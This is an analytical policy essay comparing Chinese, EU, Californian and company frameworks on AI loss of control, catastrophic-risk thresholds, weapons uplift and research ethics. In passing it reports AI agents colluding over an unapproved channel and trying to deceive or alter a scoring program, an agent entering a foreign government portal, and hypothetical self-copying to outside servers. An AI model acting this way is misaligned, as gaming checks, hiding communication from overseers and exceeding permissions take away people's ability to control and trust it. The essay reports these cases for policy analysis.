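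Those company policies are the least "Western" of the group. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a policy, including Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. The companies write and can revise these policies themselves. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time.

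California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the state can fine a company for breaking its own rules. A Chinese regulator who uses TC260's guidance as a standard does something similar, but without a stated penalty.

Two other texts are not binding. The International AI Safety Report 2026 reviews the science for governments, and its contributors include two scientists from Tsinghua University. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) is a proposal from Apollo Research, a research organisation in London.

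These sources are less independent than they look. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired one of the groups that wrote the EU code, chairs the International AI Safety Report and took part in the London meeting of scientists in April 2026. Where the three agree, his involvement may be part of the reason.

### Loss of control on four points

| Text | What loss of control means | Evidence | Trigger for action | Remedy |
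|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 3.0 | AI breaks away from human control; no minimum harm | Unnamed industry reports | Risk grade, without numbers | Permissions, human approval, shutdown |
| EU code | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Developer's assessment | Launch of a model with systemic risk | No release if the risk is unacceptable |
| SB 53 | Model evades its developer or user and does very large damage | Developer's assessment | New model, or an incident | Disclosure and reporting |
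| Google DeepMind's framework | Model interferes with direction, modification or shutdown | Company's own tests | Capability threshold | Safety review, tighter security |
| International AI Safety Report | Regaining control is extremely hard or impossible | Review of research | None | None prescribed |
| Apollo Research | Three grades, by severity and persistence | 130 works, 12 scenarios | High-stakes use | Limits on use, tools and permissions |

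The EU code, Google DeepMind and TC260 share much the same core idea of loss of control. An appendix to the EU code describes people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's concern that misaligned models, whose behaviour departs from what people intended, might interfere with these same three abilities. In its box on unexpected behaviour, TC260 is concerned about whether people can still control and interrupt a model and trust its safety tests.

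The texts differ more on how severe an event has to be. In California, a model that evades its developer's control poses a "catastrophic risk" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The main criterion in the International AI Safety Report is permanence. According to Zaobao's summary, full loss of control means that regaining control would be extremely difficult or even impossible.

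Apollo Research found that existing definitions of loss of control disagreed too much to be useful, so it extracted 12 concrete scenarios from 130 works and compared how much harm each would do and how hard it would be to stop. The mildest group, "deviation", covers events that fall short of the economic threshold US agencies use for national-level disasters. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

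TC260's clause on escape has no such scale. It covers both AI acquiring outside resources, which has already happened, and AI competing with humanity for control, which has not.

Because of these differences, two officials at either end of an incident channel could describe the same incident very differently while each following their own texts. For example, an AI system might copy itself to outside servers, and engineers might need a week and $300 million to remove every copy, with nobody hurt. The International AI Safety Report wouldn't count this as full loss of control, because people regained control. Apollo Research would call it deviation or bounded loss of control, depending on where exactly the American threshold lies. In California, the damage would be too small to count as a catastrophe, though the developer would probably have to report the incident. A Chinese official could file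 it under agent misbehaviour or, since self-replication is on TC260's list, under AI escaping human control.

The evidence comes from a small pool of mostly American incidents. The test escape in TC260's box closely resembles the July intrusion at Hugging Face. Zaobao gives more detail from the investigation by the non-profits METR and Redwood Research. The agents got stuck on a task, exchanged information through an unapproved message channel and looked together for ways to deceive or alter the scoring program. An outside investigation of a named company is much better evidence than "industry reports", and a Chinese regulator could cite it as easily as an American regulator could.

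Apollo Research's 130 works, by contrast, show what experts imagine, and a scenario doesn't become more likely because many people have written about it. Measurement is also at an early stage. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists loss-of-control risk assessment among the subjects that still need research, which suggests that nobody has a settled method for it.

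The accounts differ most in what triggers a response. Signatories of the EU code have to send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before they put it on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They also promise to base "go/no-go decisions" about developing, releasing and using a model on whether its risks are acceptable, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025). They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

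California requires developers to report certain incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. Developers report to California's Office of Emergency Services, but SB 53 does not require them to tell a foreign victim, such as Australia after an OpenAI agent entered its government portal.

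Chinese officials don't need a numerical trigger to hold a product back. Outlook India reports that in 2023 Chinese companies delayed chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. That political decision covered a whole class of products and had little to do with what any one model could do. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, expects something similar for open-weight models. Trivium's podcast *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* describes a major security incident as the one thing that could change Beijing's attitude to releasing them. Any restrictions would then come after the damage, when the models were already on other people's computers.

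Chinese and Western remedies overlap considerably for ordinary agents. Apollo Research advises developers to look outside the model, at where people use it, what tools it has and which permissions it holds. Its researchers focused on these factors partly because they consider capability tests too immature to govern by. Apollo also recommends least privilege, as TC260 does for agents.

Apollo Research is also more pessimistic. It expects economic pressure to erode these limits until society reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which one malfunction could set off a disaster. Its first recommendation is to avoid or delay that state, if necessary by not using a system at all. TC260 calls for controls on the systems people build, but its advice on escape does not suggest leaving a system unbuilt.

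Some people in China trust the state to deal with a rogue AI instead. NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'* describes their view that the authorities could shut the AI down, black out the internet and detain whoever was responsible. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia argues more cautiously that central authority over infrastructure may leave China better placed than the United States to respond to an AI disaster. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment replies that neither government seems prepared for a real loss of control. A blackout would also not stop copies of the AI on servers abroad.

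### Three grading factors beside a capability threshold

The Framework grades risk by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use. Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that, under the September 2025 version of DeepMind's framework, a model reached one such level if it could "fully automate the work" of any Google team trying to make AI more capable. A model at that level needed Security Level 4, the strictest protection in DeepMind's framework.

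A model that only 40 employees use, for AI research inside the company, would still meet that threshold if it could do the work of any such team. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a detailed argument that it has reduced the risks to a manageable level, before it launches such a model to the public or, since 2025, deploys it internally on a large scale. Use by 40 employees might not count as large-scale. On the Chinese factors, the same model would score high for intelligence but very low for scale, and AI research isn't an obviously sensitive setting like a hospital or a power station. Its grade would depend on how a regulator combined the three factors. That uncertainty is awkward because TC260 warns in the preface to version 3.0 that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

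The result is the opposite for a mediocre chatbot with 100 million lonely users, which the Chinese scale factor would cover but no threshold for automating research would.

Google DeepMind's wording also has a weakness, because a team can become much faster without being "fully" automated. If AI does 95% of the team's work almost instantly and people do the other 5% at their old speed, the team can work up to 20 times as fast. The company also has protocols for models that accelerate AI research to "potentially destabilizing levels". These might cover such a team, but someone would have to decide what counts as destabilising. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels to spot less extreme risks sooner. A newsletter analysis of that update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes it as an improvement but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement,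 with limited accountability to outsiders.

Chinese developers also use capability thresholds. According to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), DeepSeek's three-level policy compares each new model with the best existing ones, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework has "yellow lines" and "red lines". The contrast is therefore largely between companies, which know what their models can do, and a standards committee that writes for hospitals, factories and app makers.

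Western lawmakers use a cruder measure, the amount of computing used in training. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while California's law applies above 10²⁶. Developers can check in advance whether these rules apply to them, which they could not do with the unspecified "certain threshold" in version 1.0 of the Framework. But neither limit would cover a small, specialised biology model.

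### Weapons uplift and research ethics

Western AI frameworks mostly treat biological risk as a matter of uplift, the extra ability a model gives someone to do harm. A European Commission press release quoted by ASIS International refers to "lowering barriers for the development of chemical or biological weapons". SB 53 covers "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing such a weapon.

California also excludes a model's output from catastrophic risk if the same information is publicly accessible elsewhere, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. TC260's entry on weapons knowledge, by contrast, starts from the concern that a model has absorbed basic public science and can retrieve more of it. A model that explained a published paper to a terrorist would fit the Chinese entry well, but in California a lawyer would have to argue that the explanation added something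 to the paper.

Western rules cover research ethics, though neither SB 53 nor the EU code's list of main risks mentions it. A well-meant gene-editing trial that kills one child, like the one at Xinhua Hospital, falls outside both, but Western countries regulate such trials through hospital ethics boards, medicines agencies and research funders, most of which long predate AI frameworks.

Some of those rules deal with AI. In May 2024 the White House issued a policy on dual-use research and on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It encouraged institutions to oversee computer models, including AI, that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. This is close to the Chinese concern, but it came from research policy, four months before version 1.0 of the Framework. The advice was voluntary, and in May 2025 an executive order required officials to replace the policy within 120 days, a deadline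 they missed. A replacement may have followed in 2026, so the 2024 policy is good evidence that American officials had seen the problem, but not of what laboratories must do today.

The European Commission's guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research are another counterexample. However, the AI Act exempts models built solely for scientific research. A protein-design tool used only in the laboratory could therefore fall outside the Act and be subject only to research rules.

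The Chinese arrangement is also less unified than the Framework suggests. TC260 lists weapons knowledge and research ethics in one document, but the science and health authorities wrote most of the rules for ethics committees. China and the West both leave the review of experiments to specialists. China adds a single list where AI developers can see both problems and, since April 2026, ethics review measures written specifically for AI.

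Anthropic's five disclosed cases illustrate a drawback of the split approach. An ethics committee would have been better placed than the company to judge the scientists' projects, but neither the Western frameworks described here nor the Chinese Framework connects the company's monitoring to such a committee.

China's list of biological dangers is longer than Europe's, but NDTV reports that Chinese law does not require testing whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A company that has signed the EU code must assess that risk before launch.

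### A long list or a short one

According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*, the EU code singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and the manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions. The Chinese Framework covers all four and many others. Among the others, OhmyNews picks out content that threatens ideological security, cognitive warfare, information cocoons (in which people see only what suits them), damage to cultural diversity and the limits set by carbon targets. It sums up the American fear as technology escaping humans, whereas the Chinese fear is that it will escape the order of state and society.

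The two lists differ sharply on supply chains. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports export controls on advanced chips, and The News International reports that some analysts see these controls as a way of pacing AI that the United States forces on China. TC260 lists the same controls as an inherent safety risk. Shared vocabulary will not resolve this disagreement over whether the controls reduce risk or create it.

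A long list of risks can draw attention away from the extreme ones. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down AI Safety* makes this argument about international AI summits, where a widening agenda risks "diluting participants' attention and leading to shallow engagement". The argument also applies to companies. A developer with 12 safety staff could assign three people to each of the EU's four risks. If it divided them evenly among the nearly 30 risks in version 2.0, each risk would get less than half of one person's time.

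Incentives in China worsen the imbalance in how companies assign staff. SCSP, an American policy group that focuses on competition with China, writes that Chinese developers worry most about politically sensitive content because a violation can endanger their business. A manager with one free engineer will probably assign that engineer to content, since a model that insults a leader causes trouble the same day, while one that hides its abilities may never cause any.

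A broad definition of catastrophic risk can cover serious harms that arrive slowly. California's definition requires a single incident. If a popular chatbot gave fatal medical advice to one person a week, 52 people would die in a year, but each death would be a separate incident, far below the threshold of more than 50 deaths. Ten thousand frauds of $200,000 each would cost $2 billion and also fall outside the definition. The Framework's class of derivative risks and its scale factor are much better suited to harms like these.

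Companies may also neglect risks that their own frameworks leave out. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a preprint developed with help from an AI model, examines how developers choose which risks to prioritise and calls the neglected ones "orphan risks". These choices look somewhat arbitrary. According to iTnews, OpenAI decided in April 2025 to stop testing models for persuasion before release. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

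Some Western lists are also long. ALLAI (2025) notes that signatories of the EU code must also look for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, including harm to democratic processes. Early drafts put fundamental rights among the main risks. The drafters later moved them to a second tier, on the grounds that companies that build products with a model know more about its uses than the developer does.

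That two-tier design addresses much of the complaint about dilution. Developers must always examine four extreme or fast-moving dangers, and which others they look for depends on the model. TC260 could adopt the same design without removing anything from the Chinese list. The list's length is a smaller problem than the lack of a separate, compulsory test for the few risks on it that could kill very large numbers of people.

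This breadth also creates a political problem. "Human control" can mean that a user is able to stop a machine or that the Party is able to stop the user, and SCSP asks which Xi Jinping has in mind. A chatbot that accurately answers a question about Tiananmen and shuts down on command would not count as a loss of control under the EU code. But a Chinese content regulator would see a failure, and might well describe it with the same word, *anquan*, that covers a model copying itself.

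### Whether the experts agree

Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, told Reuters in September 2026 that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. His colleague Gabriel Wagner sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume. (The News International gives Wagner's employer as Concordia University, apparently by mistake.) Concordia AI works on international cooperation and belongs to TC260's working group, so both men have a professional interest in finding agreement, but their claim is easy to test.

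The Chinese Framework and the EU recognise many of the same dangers. All four of the EU's main risks appear in the Framework, and the two define loss of control similarly. According to Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025), Tse's list consists of misuse, accidents, loss of control and wider social risks such as labour market disruption. The last item is in the Chinese Framework but not among the EU's main four, so Tse's list combines the two traditions.

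*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, goes further and argues that the major powers themselves are starting to agree on the most catastrophic risks. It concedes that the evidence is scattered.

In *China is scared of AI*, Kyle Chan (2026) disputes the idea that the two countries share the same concerns. Chan argues that Chinese leaders worry less about an existential threat than about deepfakes of politicians, psychological dependence and unrest. Chan says Chinese companies have less computing power and believe that runaway self-improvement is still far off, and that policymakers seem to share that view. An agreement to slow down would make little sense to them if they don't expect a crisis soon.

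Version 3.0 of the Framework counts partly against Chan, because TC260 writes that the trend towards self-improvement has already appeared. But the rest of Chinese policy supports Chan's view of priorities. SCSP cites a government target for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and 90% by 2030. There is no comparable official target for testing whether agents resist shutdown. SCSP describes the American debate as one between safety and speed, and the Chinese debate as one between political control and speed.

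The phrase "framed and prioritised" is therefore accurate but understated, because a difference in priority can decide whether anyone runs a test. According to Concordia AI's own count, reported by NDTV, only five of China's ten leading AI companies published safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026.

The claim should also be limited to experts, because political leaders differ. In September 2026 US president Donald Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax", while Xi said that AI must stay under human control. American scientists may be closer to their Chinese colleagues on this subject than to their own president. Schaefer adds that Beijing takes the risks seriously but won't accept that China's progress is the problem, which is a disagreement about power rather than about how AI works.

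The best evidence of agreement among scientists comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading researchers from China, the West and elsewhere. At the series' London meeting in April 2026, scientists from Tsinghua and Berkeley jointly called for government action against AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse.

An earlier statement from the Dialogues put more weight on AI escaping control. Fortune (2024) reported in September that three Turing Award winners and a dozen other scientists had warned that losing human control of AI, or its malicious use, could be catastrophic "for all of humanity". TC260 had released version 1.0, with its first clause on AI seizing control, eight days before that report. The idea was clearly familiar to experts in both countries, though the timing doesn't prove that either group influenced the other.

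The statements are weaker evidence of how common these views are, because largely the same people keep signing them. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a list of participants, shows that Yao signed the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice, and Geoffrey Hinton signed the last two. Researchers who think the danger is exaggerated, such as Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, also have less reason to attend the dialogues.

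The London statement's emphasis on attacks by non-state groups may also explain why the signatories could agree. A scientist can sign a sentence about terrorists without taking a position on chips, open-weight models or which country leads in AI. The signatories also cannot commit their governments to anything.
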